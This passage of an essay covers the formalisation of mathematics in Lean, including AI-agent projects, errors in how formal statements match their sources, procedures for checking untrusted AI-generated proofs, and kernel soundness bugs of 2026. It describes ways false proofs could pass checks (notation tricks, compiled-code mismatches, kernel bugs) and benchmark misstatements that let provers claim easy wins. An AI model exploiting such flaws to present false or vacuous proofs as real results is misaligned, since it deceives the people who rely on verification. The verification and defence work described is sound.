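The next well-known project, a formalisation of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, was much faster. The conjecture concerns sets that are almost closed under addition. Let A be a set of bit strings of equal length, added bit by bit without carrying. If the sums of pairs from A give at most K times as many strings as A contains, the conjecture predicts that a modest number of shifted copies of one subgroup no larger than A cover A. Timothy Gowers, Ben Green, Freddie Manners and Terence Tao proved in November 2023 that at most 2K^12 copies are enough. Tao then organised the formalisation in Lean, and volunteers finished it in about three weeks.

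Almost every part of the project needed the Ruzsa distance, but at the start there was no working definition of it. One suggestion, recorded in the Lean community's chat archive, was to write placeholder lemmas about the distance so that people could begin anyway. Tao (2023) was struck by how far the work could be divided. Contributors could prove a lemma without fully understanding the overall argument, mathematicians who did understand it could edit the blueprint without knowing how Lean works, and Lean experts could improve the code without being experts in the subject. Two people from very different backgrounds could also have a useful discussion about one small formal step.

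The Equational Theories Project ran from September 2024 to 14 April 2025 and covered 22 million possible implications between algebraic laws. Its report has 34 authors, but programs did most of the proving. About 8.2 million of the implications are true. Bolan and colleagues needed direct proofs for only 10,657 of them, because if one law implies a second and the second implies a third, the first implies the third. Automated theorem provers could supply all of these direct proofs, and people wrote a very small number by hand. For the 13.9 million false implications, programs tried small multiplication tables and simple linear formulas as counterexamples. People proposed new kinds of automated attack, rewrote computer-generated proofs so that others could read them, and worked on the few hardest cases.

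I think this project is weak evidence that insight can be divided, because the task was a list of separate questions from the start and nobody had to find the lemmas. The Liquid Tensor and Freiman–Ruzsa teams each had to divide a single argument.

### AI agents take over the gaps

By 2026, AI agents (programs that use a language model to carry out multi-step tasks) could fill most gaps in a formalisation and write many of the statements. Mathematicians call this use of AI to translate ordinary mathematics into a formal language "autoformalisation".

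*A Lean Formalization of Hamilton's Three-Manifold Theorem* (Chow, Liao and Qin, 2026) formalises a 1982 result by Richard Hamilton. He proved that if a closed, connected three-dimensional space has a geometry with positive Ricci curvature (a kind of average curvature), it also has one whose curvature is positive and the same everywhere. His method later led to the proof of the Poincaré conjecture. The Lean version has 1,945,081 lines, far more than its three authors could read.

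Their agents work at three levels. A "leader" keeps track of the theorem, the route and the conventions, an "orchestrator" maintains the list of open lemmas, and short-lived "workers" each receive one limited task, such as proving a lemma, trying to refute it, or searching the library for it. They start from the final theorem and work downwards. When a proof lacks an ingredient, the agent leaves a hole, and Lean displays the exact statement needed, which becomes the next lemma. The authors remained responsible for the target theorem, the definitions, the conventions and the choice of route, and they followed a later argument instead of Hamilton's original one.

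People contributed less to the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, a team of Claude agents produced 29,511 theorems in about 13 million lines from 7 to 17 August 2026. People wrote only one line of Lean, the statement of the goal. They also occasionally commented on priorities, such as by asking the agents to finish a theorem of Barry Mazur's soon.

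Earlier attempts had failed. Anthropic reports in its announcement that the agents made some progress, then lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating well. The later attempt instead used Prove2Me, a platform Chen and colleagues built, which keeps every statement in a shared dependency graph. DAPLab (2026), a laboratory at Columbia University, describes a proof of this size as too large and interconnected for any single agent.

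Agents usually checked that a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma after reasoning about a case that it should have computed. Another agent computed the case and found a counterexample before anyone had worked on a proof. Prove2Me checks each proof only against the statements it cites, so after the run the team recompiled all 29,511 theorems and then built them as one Lean project to confirm that they fitted together.

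Buzzard had been leading a human project with the same goal, funded from 2024 to 2029. In a post on Xena titled *FLT: Anthropic has beaten me to it*, he conceded that the agents had finished first. He is formalising a modern proof, while the agents followed a 1995 account of Wiles's argument by Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Richard Taylor.

### The cost of a page

In October 2023, while still learning Lean, Tao needed 200 lines of code to formalise a proof of less than a page. About 50 of those lines covered a step that the paper had treated as a routine calculus exercise. Later that month, each line of another proof took him about an hour. At 40 lines to a page, one page would take a working week, or $2,000 if an expert's time costs $50 an hour.

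For comparison, Chen and colleagues cite a 500-page graduate textbook on algebraic combinatorics that Fabian Gloeckle and colleagues formalised in 2026. It took 30,000 AI agents seven days and about $100,000 of computing, or $200 a page. On these figures, AI made formalising a page about ten times cheaper. The estimate is rough, since Tao was a beginner working on a research paper, and the $100,000 excludes the time of the people who ran the project. The saving in time is clearer, since one person working at Tao's pace would need about ten years for 500 pages.

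Costs may have fallen further since then. On Prove2Me, two contributors with ordinary AI subscriptions completed a project based on the textbook *Bandit Algorithms* in 13 days, producing 151,000 lines. Chen and colleagues put the price at $400, but they warn against comparing this with the $100,000, because a flat monthly fee doesn't measure the computing used. They also can't tell how much of the improvement came from stronger models and how much from better coordination.

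### What did not split

In the human projects, almost anyone could take on a lemma, but few people could write the plan. Commelin and Patrick Massot edited and expanded the Liquid Tensor blueprint, which was based on Scholze's lecture notes. Tao wrote the Freiman–Ruzsa blueprint, mostly before the Lean work began. He came to think that writing and maintaining the blueprint mattered as much as the formalising, and that a larger project would need a group of people to handle the blueprint.

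The Liquid Tensor Experiment set out to formalise Scholze's proof, which used a construction called a Breen–Deligne resolution. The existence of these resolutions depends on results in homotopy theory that nobody had formalised. The team noticed that the proof needed only some of the resolution's properties, and that a simpler construction by Saunders Mac Lane also had them. The switch required a lemma that they could not find in the literature. Someone given only the task "prove that Breen–Deligne resolutions exist" would have had no reason to look for an alternative.

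Statements that several people rely on are also hard to leave to individual contributors. Chen and colleagues describe agents formalising the same lemma in incompatible ways, so that nobody can combine their results, or getting a statement subtly wrong, so that every proof that uses it inherits the error. On Prove2Me, a human "captain" therefore approves the main theorem, its definitions and a list of milestone lemmas in advance, and agents are free to invent everything in between. The Liquid Tensor team had taken similar care, testing its definitions on familiar examples.

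The Fermat project is the strongest evidence that AI systems can do this part as well. The agents wrote the definitions and intermediate statements, maintained a shared plan, and revised it when a lemma turned out to be false. Darmon, Diamond and Taylor had already laid out the argument for human readers, and the opening steps followed the blueprint of Buzzard's project. The agents divided this known proof into tens of thousands of pieces, which involved much more than filling gaps but did not require them to discover the idea.

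Their division of the work was also wasteful. About two in five of the theorem statements inside the proof files repeat one from another file word for word, and one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. When Anthropic asked Claude to assess the result, it answered that the proof was not readable as mathematics and would fail most of mathlib's mechanical entry rules. These flaws matter to someone who wants to build on the work, but not to someone who only wants to know whether Fermat's Last Theorem is true. The theorem's statement mentions only whole numbers, addition and powers, so a badly chosen definition in the middle of the proof cannot change what it means. The statement of Hamilton's theorem, however, includes Ricci curvature, so a reader has to trust or check its formal definition.

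## Checking that the formal statement says what was meant

The kernel compares expressions by fixed rules and ignores what names mean. If someone replaced "Ricci curvature" with a random string throughout the proof of Hamilton's theorem, the kernel would still accept it. The kernel also ignores comments that explain in English what a theorem is supposed to say. It therefore accepts a valid proof of the wrong statement. As Coretto points out, it also accepts a theorem that assumes more than the paper it came from.

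An overseer who wants to rely on a theorem has to check its fidelity, that is, whether the formal statement matches the mathematics its author had in mind.

### How a statement goes wrong

Lean accepts the following three theorems. The keyword `example` introduces a theorem without a name.

```lean
example : (3 - 5 : ℕ) = 0 := rfl
example : ∃ x : ℝ, 1 / x = 0 := ⟨0, div_zero 1⟩
example (n : ℕ) (h : n < 0) : RiemannHypothesis :=
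  absurd h (Nat.not_lt_zero n)
```

In Lean, 3 − 5 is 0 because subtracting one natural number from another has to give a natural number. As a result, some familiar equations don't always hold for natural numbers. For example, a − b + b = a is false when a is 3 and b is 5, because the left side is 5.

In ordinary mathematics 1/0 is undefined, but in Lean it is 0. A Lean function must return a value for every input of the right type, so mathlib assigns convenient values where mathematicians leave the result undefined. This causes no contradiction, because the library's lemmas about division require a nonzero divisor wherever they need one. The convention can expose a forgotten condition. Mejari, Piga and Forgione (2026), in *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs*, estimate an unknown number θ from a measurement y = φθ by computing y/φ. If φ is 0, the estimate in Lean is 0 whatever θ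 is, so nobody can prove the estimate correct without assuming φ ≠ 0.

The last theorem derives the Riemann hypothesis from the assumption that some natural number is below 0. No such number exists, and a contradictory hypothesis implies everything, so the theorem is valid but useless. Real cases are harder to spot. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) report one in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, from CombiBench, a collection of combinatorics problems in Lean. The problem involved the smallest period N of a repeating sequence, and its formal version required that no number below N be a period. But 0 always counts as a period, since shifting a sequence by zero places changes nothing. No positive N could meet the condition, so the problem had a trivial proof.

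A formal statement can be wrong because "for every" and "there is" come in the wrong order. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a large public repository of research problems stated in Lean and gives several examples of corrected mistakes. Erdős problem 944 is about whether graphs with a certain property exist. In the original Lean version, "for every set of points" came before "there is a graph", so the statement required such a graph on every set of points, even a set with only one. Another problem was about whether the upper limit of f(n)/n is infinite, but a misplaced bracket made Lean take the upper limit of the truth values of "f(n)/n = ∞" instead.

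The Lean version of a problem in ProverBench, another collection, omits an assumption. The problem is about integer solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy. Substituting u = y − 2x turns the equation into u² − 3x² = 1, whose positive solutions satisfy u + x√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ for some n. The Lean version does not define u, so it asserts its formula for every integer u, which is absurd. The English version was already wrong, because it swapped u and x in the formula.

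The errors that are hardest to notice are in definitions. A contributor to the Formal Conjectures repository defined "all coefficients of the polynomial are odd" by requiring the coefficient of x^i to be odd for every natural number i. In mathlib, a polynomial has the coefficient 0 at every power above its degree, and 0 is even, so no polynomial satisfied the definition. Another contributor wanted to divide a group into non-overlapping pieces and used mathlib's notion of a partition. That notion is fine in itself, but for subgroups it only requires the pieces to generate the group together, while the problem needed every element to lie in one of the pieces.

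Sometimes the Lean author translates the source faithfully, but the source itself contains an error. Mejari and his co-authors formalised a lemma from a standard engineering textbook about recovering a noise signal from its filtered version. The book states the lemma without qualification, but it holds with probability 1 and fails for some exceptional noise sequences.

### How often it happens

Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited five collections of Lean problems that developers use as benchmarks for AI provers. Their programs scanned 13 published versions of these collections, with 10,318 problems, counting a problem once for each version that contains it. When a program found a division, for example, it tried to prove from the hypotheses that the divisor is not zero, and issued a warning if it failed. Other programs searched for counterexamples and for contradictory hypotheses.

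The scan produced 4,833 findings. Most are only warnings, but 398 come with a certificate that a machine can check, such as a counterexample. Of those 398, 199 arise because ProverBench's files declare statements as axioms, so a prover could "prove" such a statement by citing it. The other 199 amount to about 2% of the problems scanned. This figure undercounts the errors, because these programs can't certify that a true statement is weaker than the one its author wanted.

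Comparing the English and Lean versions by hand finds far more errors. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) checked miniF2F, a benchmark of 488 competition problems that the audit also covered. They found mismatches in more than half the problems and corrected over 300 Lean statements. Only 16 problems were unprovable. Many others were easier than the original because the Lean version left out part of the question, added a helpful assumption, or covered only non-negative numbers.

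These mistakes distorted measurements of AI systems. Developers had reported that AI translators formalised about 97% of miniF2F correctly and that provers solved about 70%. Ospanov and colleagues combined a translator with a prover. The combined system started from the English problem and received credit only for proving that problem. Its success rate was about 36%. On their corrected version of the benchmark, the rate rose to 70% with the best pair of models.

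The problems in Formal Conjectures come from research, and reviewers with knowledge of both Lean and the relevant mathematics check every contribution. The repository holds 7,559 statements. Its contributors have fixed 291 that did not express the intended mathematics:

| What went wrong | Number fixed |
| --- | ---: |
| The Lean version changed a quantifier, a connective or a hypothesis | 140 |
| The author overlooked a Lean convention, such as 3 − 5 = 0 | 103 |
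| The source left a condition unstated because experts would assume it | 23 |
| The statement had changed as people repeated it in the literature | 15 |
| Lean parsed the expression differently, for instance because of a bracket | 9 |
| The original source contained a mathematical error | 1 |

The maintainers also audited a fixed sample of 100 solved problems and supporting statements and found at least 14 unfaithful to the originals. Of these, seven differed slightly but were still valid problems and at least as hard, four were impossible to prove, and three were weaker than intended.

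An overseer who has an accepted proof can rule out the impossible statements, since nobody could have proved them. The weak and vacuous ones remain, and they will be over-represented among the proved statements, because a prover that attempts thousands succeeds most easily on those that someone accidentally made easy. The repository's maintainers regularly run the AI prover AlphaProof on the whole collection, and when they inspect its results by hand, they find mainly misstatements.

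### Erdős problem 124

In late November 2025, Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, took only hours to prove a formal version of a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The problem had been open for almost 30 years.

The problem starts with some whole numbers, each at least 3, called bases. The sum of 1/(b − 1) over all bases b must be at least 1, as it is for 3, 4 and 7, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. A list contains all powers of all the bases in increasing order, starting with a 1 for each base. For 3, 4 and 7 it begins 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16. The question is whether every sufficiently large number is a sum of entries from the list, with each entry used at most once.

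In this form the problem has a short solution. Suppose N is the next entry. For a base d, the entries already listed are 1, d, d², …, dᵐ⁻¹, where dᵐ is at least N. These add up to (dᵐ − 1)/(d − 1), which is at least (N − 1)/(d − 1). By the condition on the reciprocals, the total over all the bases is at least N − 1, so each entry is at most one more than the sum of all the earlier ones. A known result, Brown's criterion, finishes the proof. If the entries so far can make every number up to their sum S, and the next entry is at most S + 1, then including it leaves no gaps.

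Erdős had also asked a harder question in a 1996 paper with Stefan Burr, Ronald Graham and Wen-Ching Winnie Li. In that version, the list omits the 1s, and possibly other small powers, and the bases have no common factor. Without the small powers, the running sum can fall short of N − 1, so the argument above fails.

Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that collects Erdős's problems, explained the difference in *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), a thread in the Lean community's chat. Erdős did ask the easy version, in two fairly obscure problem collections from 1997, and Aristotle solved it correctly. The proof appears to have no bearing on the harder version. Bloom thought Erdős might have meant the harder version and misstated it, though he called this speculation. Terence Tao, quoted in Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*, said that Erdős had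 omitted a key hypothesis and that nobody had noticed until Aristotle found the solution.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe the case as an undetected misformalisation. Bloom's account is more convincing, because the easy problem is in print. The Lean file did contain an error, an unintended extra hypothesis, but Aristotle's proof didn't use it. The important mismatch was between two published versions of the problem, and comparing the Lean code with the website would not have shown it. Before Bloom replied in the thread, Kevin Buzzard had rightly asked for someone who cared about Erdős problems to confirm the statement "before everyone goes crazy".

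A similar doubt arose a few weeks later. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* recounts that the problem was vaguely worded, and that Aristotle's first proof, announced on 4 January 2026, might have addressed an unintended reading. Aristotle produced another proof by 6 January, after which mathematicians regarded the problem as solved. When new proofs can be produced this quickly, a misstatement causes little delay once someone has noticed it.

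### The overseer's procedure

The main conclusion of the Liquid Tensor Experiment, as the Lean community published it, fits on one line:

```lean
∀ i > 0, Ext i (ℳ_{p'} S) V ≅ 0
```

The group Extⁱ computed from the space of measures on S and the space V is zero for every i above 0. To confirm that this is Scholze's theorem, a reader needs to know how the project defines Ext, the measures and the two kinds of space.

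The overseer should begin by listing every definition that the statement uses, then every definition that those use, and so on, stopping at definitions from mathlib. A short program can produce the list. The overseer should read the definitions outside mathlib line by line. Experts have already reviewed those in mathlib, so it is usually enough to check that each is the right one for the purpose. The author who used "partition" for subgroups had not checked this.

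Reading a definition doesn't catch every mistake, so the next step is to prove facts that should hold if the definition is right. For example, the author of the faulty definition of "all coefficients are odd" could have tested it by trying to prove that 1 + x has this property. The claim is false under that definition because the coefficient of x² is 0, so the author would have found the mistake within minutes. Formal Conjectures contains 2,144 such test statements and another 608 that develop the basic theory of new definitions, which together make up more than a third of the repository.

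Johan Commelin and Adam Topaz planned tests of this kind in July 2022, a few days after the Liquid Tensor team finished the proof. Commelin wrote in the Lean community's chat that they wanted evidence "that we actually verified what we claimed we did". His first idea was to move all the relevant definitions into a separate directory, but this soon became messy. Topaz suggested a folder of examples instead, with proofs that the project's objects are what a mathematician would expect. Where possible, the examples would be true by definition, so that the whole proof was `rfl`. The Lean community's *lte examples* explains that the team wrote these files for mathematicians with little Lean experience, who could read them alongside the short final statement.

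One of the proposed files concerned the real numbers, which Mathlib constructs from sequences of fractions. Few readers would want to inspect that construction, so the file would show instead that the result is an ordered field in which every nonempty set with an upper bound has a least upper bound. Any two such fields are the same apart from the names of their elements, so this is enough to establish that Mathlib has constructed the real numbers.

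Commelin and Topaz later described the general idea. They call the properties through which other work uses an object its abstraction boundary. Much of algebra, for instance, needs only the properties that define an "abelian category", regardless of what the objects in it are made of. They present the boundary mainly as a way to control complexity while building a proof, but it also helps the overseer who has to accept the result. If the listed properties determine the object, the overseer can read them and ignore the construction. Many definitions have no such characterisation. Tests then only sample the definition's behaviour, and the examples may all miss the one case in which it fails.

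A stronger check is to write a second formulation and prove that the two are equivalent. ProofNet, another of the benchmarks, originally described a "perfect set" as a closed set that equals its set of cluster points, because mathlib did not define perfect sets. A later version uses mathlib's definition. Mathematicians switch between the two without comment, but Lean requires a proof that they are equivalent. A mistake in one version would make this proof impossible unless the other version contained the same mistake.

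Finally, someone other than the prover should state the theorem, preferably before the proof exists. Rute (2025), in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, recommends "challenge files", in which a trusted person writes the statement with `sorry` in place of the proof. Whoever writes the proof then can't adjust the statement to fit what they managed to prove. Formal Conjectures has served this purpose for several results in 2026. For example, mathematicians checked a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem about polynomial maps, against a statement already in the repository.

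Writing a statement in advance does not end every dispute. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had proved that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can blow up under a smooth external force. Its Lean theorem used the repository's statement with only technical changes, but Coretto reports that Bastounis and colleagues argued that the theorem establishes less than OpenAI's paper claims. Some theorems also have no ready-made statement. A participant in Rute's discussion thought that famous conjectures were manageable, but that an average referee would find it very hard to confirm that the Lean version of some lemma in a preprint matches the text.

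### How much there is to read

The amount of reading depends on how much the statement relies on definitions outside mathlib, and hardly at all on the length of the proof. The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem is one line about whole numbers, although the proof runs to millions of lines. The statement of Hamilton's theorem uses four notions defined in the project: a closed three-dimensional space, positive Ricci curvature, constant positive sectional curvature and a spherical space form. These rely on the project's own definitions of connections and curvature, and a geometer would want to read them all. Checking this statement takes much more work than checking Fermat's, although the proof is a seventh as long. Chow and colleagues expect AI systems to produce far more formal proof than anyone could review line by line, and they propose to concentrate human scrutiny on definitions and statements.

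Writing the missing definitions can take a lot of work. *On Some Problems from the Kourovka Notebook* (2026), which reports Aristotle's solutions to eight open problems in group theory, notes that the amount of work has nothing to do with how hard the problem is. Buzzard's team has stated 50 theorems from recent issues of the *Annals of Mathematics* in Lean. He explains in *The Annals Challenge*, on Xena, that this required many new definitions, which the team added to mathlib. In November 2025, Buzzard pointed out that mathlib could not yet express even the famous Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, which says that two quantities attached to certain curves are equal, because it lacked a definition of either quantity.

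### How well AI systems check fidelity

AI systems now write many formal statements, so it would help if they could also check them, but published tests of this show mixed results. Ospanov and colleagues examined an automated judge that translates the Lean statement back into English, then checks whether the result agrees with the original English. It approved about 97% of the statements from a translator called Herald, of which people accepted about 66%. For Kimina, a better translator, the judge approved 98% and people accepted 89%, so the judge's scores barely distinguished the two translators.

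Ammanamanchi and colleagues had the opposite problem when they tested models on 92 problems whose errors they already knew. They asked a separate question for each of six types of error. GPT-5.2 found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its alarms were correct. It did best on wrong definitions and missing conditions, and worst on mistakes in the English problem itself, followed by mistranslated goals and premises. At these rates, a model can narrow down what people need to check, but they still have to dismiss about three false alarms for every real error. Stronger models released since may do better.

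Such checks are already cheap enough to run on every statement in a project. *Fyan* (2026) presents a system that matches pieces of the informal text with pieces of the Lean statement before giving a verdict, and treats a missing verdict as a failure. One audit cost about 0.15 yuan (two US cents), roughly 20 times as much as only asking the same model whether the two versions agree.

AI provers provide firmer evidence than AI judges. If a prover refutes a statement or derives a contradiction from its hypotheses, the kernel can check the result, so nobody has to trust the model's opinion. Formal Conjectures runs AlphaProof on new submissions for this reason. The prover catches statements that are false, vacuous or suspiciously easy, but not a hard, true statement about the wrong concept. AI translators do make that kind of mistake. In the Kourovka project, Aristotle usually stated the problem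 correctly, but when it didn't, it used a different definition from the intended one or mixed features of several definitions.

### The judgement that remains

Proof assistants were appealing because an overseer could accept a proof without the long training needed to produce it, but checking the definitions still requires training. To write the test for polynomials with odd coefficients, someone has to know that 1 + x should count as one. The equivalent knowledge for Ricci curvature or Ext takes years to acquire. No rule supplies it, because the expected properties of a concept come from people who already understand it.

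Checking the statement still takes much less expertise than finding the proof. Graduate students learn what positive Ricci curvature means, while Hamilton's proof started a research field. A definition that experts have checked once can also be reused in any number of later theorems. Finding most errors takes care more than deep knowledge. Of the 291 repairs in Formal Conjectures, 252 concerned problems whose informal source was accurate and explicit, so a patient reader who knew Lean could have caught the errors by comparing the two versions. The other 39 required someone who knew what the source had left out or got wrong. The true share of such errors is probably higher, because errors that only a specialist can see are the most likely to go unnoticed.

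Even careful auditors can misjudge a statement. Ammanamanchi and colleagues' main example of a missing hypothesis is an exercise from a linear algebra textbook. The exercise is to prove that for any linear map T from a finite-dimensional space V, some subspace of V shares only the zero vector with the kernel of T (the vectors that T sends to zero) and has the same image under T as V does. The Lean version omits "finite-dimensional", and the theorem is true without it, although they say it is needed. By the axiom of choice, one of Lean's standard axioms, every subspace of any vector space has a complement, and a complement of the kernel has both required properties. Restoring the hypothesis would match the textbook more closely but make the theorem weaker.

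## Running the checker and deciding what to trust

Once an overseer is satisfied with the statement, they have to decide whether the proof is valid. Mathematicians have traditionally left this decision to referees. Referees make mistakes too, so a proof assistant doesn't have to be infallible to improve on them.

### How well referees do

In August 1998, Thomas Hales and Sam Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no packing of equal balls is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. The *Annals of Mathematics* gave the proof to a dozen referees instead of the usual one to three. According to *Proving the Proof* (Szpiro, 2006), the computer code and its inputs and outputs filled 3 gigabytes, which nobody could have read in full. The referees settled for checking consistency and reconstructing the thinking behind each step, and they held seminars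 that ran for whole academic years. In July 2002, they reported that they had found no errors and were 99 percent certain that the proof was sound. Robert MacPherson, an editor of the journal, wrote to Hales that the referees would never be able to certify it, "because they have run out of energy".

In January 2003, Hales announced Flyspeck, a project to produce a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture. In *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (Hales, 2024), he describes it as an effort to bypass the referees. It took about 20 work-years and ended in 2014 with half a million lines, most of them written for the proof assistant HOL Light. A laptop can process the main part in about five hours, but about a thousand inequalities need another 5,000 hours of processor time. At least three groups have run every part, and Mark Adams re-checked the main part with a separate program, HOL Zero.

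Hales, Adams and colleagues (2015) report in *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* that the original argument for the "main estimate", the most technically difficult part of the text, contained an error that had to be corrected. The referees had missed it, though they were right about the theorem. Hales and his colleagues also fixed hundreds of small errors. They still can't certify the original proof, because they formalised a version that they had rewritten for the purpose.

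Hales calls a translation between two proof assistants the weakest link in Flyspeck. The team checked one of the project's three large calculations, a classification of graphs, in Isabelle. They then translated its conclusion by hand into HOL Light, where it remains an unproved assumption. Each proof assistant checked its own part, but no program checked that the two versions of the conclusion agree.

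The four-colour theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. The first proof, from the 1970s, used a computer to go through about a billion cases, and many mathematicians doubted that anyone could review such a program properly. Georges Gonthier's *The Four Colour Theorem* describes his formal proof, a single Coq program that contains both the calculations and the proof that they establish the theorem. A person needs to review only the statement, and Coq checks the other 99.8% of the program.

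Mathematicians also disagree about short proofs. Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, asked 109 research mathematicians whether one argument in undergraduate calculus was a valid proof, and found substantial disagreement. Applied mathematicians accepted it more often than pure mathematicians. Those who rejected it were more confident than those who accepted it. Most of those who accepted it did not change their minds when shown an objection that other mathematicians had raised.

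A study of one argument can't show how common such disagreements are. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians’ disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians to judge five arguments. Davies, Alcock and Jones (2021) report that more than 98% agreed on three of them, accepting the typical proofs and rejecting an argument that relied only on empirical evidence. They were divided on the other two: 39% accepted a proof that relied on a picture, and 62% accepted a computer-assisted proof. Mathematicians therefore seem to agree about familiar kinds of proof, but that agreement is less help to someone judging an unfamiliar argument from an AI system.

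Refereeing also depends on knowing the subject. For *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, Weber (2008) watched eight mathematicians judge arguments in number theory. They sometimes proved a doubtful step rigorously, but they also reasoned informally and tried examples. Students do much worse. In an earlier study by Lara Alcock and Weber, only six of thirteen mathematics students rejected a flawed proof, and only two of those six had a good reason.

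Publication doesn't guarantee that anyone will check a proof again. Greiffenhagen, writing in *Social Studies of Science*, cites research finding that when mathematicians read papers for their own work, they tend to look for passages with ideas they can use rather than read from start to end.

### Checking a proof from a stranger

*Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, whose code tries to trick the user or exploit a bug. It treats every unreviewed AI-generated proof as malicious. This precaution is sensible whatever the AI system was trying to do, because nobody knows what an unread file contains.

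Each of the following checks catches something that the earlier ones miss.

1. Compile the project. This catches unfinished proofs and invalid ones that a faulty tactic has built. If all is well, the editor shows blue check marks beside the theorem. Unfortunately, the marks also appear when the theorem cites a lemma whose proof is `sorry`.

2. List the axioms. The command `#print axioms`, followed by the theorem's name, lists every axiom on which the theorem depends, even through a long chain of lemmas. If `sorryAx` is on the list, something is unfinished. Any other name besides the three standard axioms is an extra assumption. The list also reveals whether the proof relies on the output of compiled code, in which case the overseer has to trust Lean's compiler as well as its kernel.

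3. Replay the stored proofs. A Lean file can contain programs, and a program can record a theorem as proved without sending its proof to the kernel. The tool `lean4checker` catches this by passing the stored proofs through the kernel again.

4. Compare the theorem with a trusted copy of the statement. Lean lets users change what notation means, so a file could display the Riemann hypothesis and prove 2 = 2. A tool called Comparator catches this.

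5. Export the proof and re-check it with an independent checker. A separately written program can catch a bug in Lean's own kernel, unless the program has a bug that lets the same proof through.

*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, by the security company Trail of Bits, shows why the second check matters. In September 2026, the company was using the AI model GPT-5.6 to review code when it found a Lean function whose compiled version disagreed with its logical definition. A very short file used this contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem and received the blue check marks. The kernel was not at fault, and the list of axioms revealed the trick because it included an extra axiom for compiled code. Lean's developers merged a first fix about three hours after the report and finished the repair five days after it.

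Comparator combines most of these checks. The overseer supplies the trusted statement as a challenge file of the kind that Rute recommends. According to Lean's *Comparator* documentation, the tool builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, so that the submission's code can't alter anything else on the computer, and exports the result as plain data. Outside the sandbox, it confirms that the theorem and all the definitions in its statement match those in the challenge file, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that the kernel accepts it. The overseer can also require the proof to pass nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in the programming language Rust.

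Compiling a Lean file runs the programs inside it. Someone who compiles a malicious submission, perhaps just to see the check marks, may let it tamper with the trusted statement. A cautious overseer therefore runs Comparator before opening the submission in Lean.

Comparator can't check whether an answer supplied by the submission is acceptable. Suppose the trusted file asks for a proposition equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, and whoever wrote the file expects "true" or "false". A submission could give the Riemann hypothesis itself as the answer, which would make the proof of equivalence trivial. The documentation therefore calls for an additional check, possibly by a person, whenever the trusted file leaves a definition open.

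After all this, the overseer still relies on the logic, at least one of the checkers, Comparator and its sandbox, and the computer that runs them.

### The soundness bugs of 2026

In 2015, Hales and colleagues wrote that experts considered it extremely unlikely for HOL Light to produce a false theorem unless someone deliberately attacked it. By 2026, people were looking for ways to attack proof assistants with help from AI systems. They found seven kernel bugs in Rocq. Lean's developers released fixes for a series of soundness bugs between 22 July and 21 August.

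Patrick Hulin found the first of these with GPT-5.6 Sol. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) explains that only a program running in the same process as the kernel could exploit it, so it didn't affect people who used Comparator.

The next bug became famous because of the Collatz conjecture, which says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you always reach 1. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" in Lean, produced with AI assistance. It contained no `sorry`, and both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda accepted it. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a small proof of "false", a statement from which everything follows, and reported the bug. The developers pushed a fix one hour later and released it the same day.

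Lean's developers then published a postmortem that traces the failure to two unrelated bugs; skybrian quotes it at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Lean's kernel did not check part of a certain kind of definition. Nanoda did check that part, but it had a different bug, which Jeremy Chen had reported and which was fixed a week before the Lean bug was reported. Kumar's proof exploited both bugs. An up-to-date nanoda would have rejected the proof, so the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) advises anyone who has to deal with malicious proofs to update both programs.

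Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, suggested that both bugs came to light at about the same time because models had become strong enough to find them.

The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), dated 10 August, lists fixes for three further soundness bugs and a possible fourth. One of them could let a false proof past Comparator unless the overseer also used an independent checker.

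The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026), dated 21 August, describes another bug, which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had reported after using the company's internal models. The result of the kernel's equality check on two expressions could depend on which comparisons it had made earlier. An OpenAI agent used this bug to produce two different false proofs, and nanoda rejected both. But nanoda and Lean's kernel both accepted a false proof based on a separate bug. The release also dealt with a memory fault in the software that runs Lean programs and with errors in old versions of an arithmetic library. Checkers that don't use those components can catch the resulting false proofs.

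Lean is not unusual in having such bugs. Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, discussed the Collatz episode in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* and noted that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants.

### Has trust only moved into software?

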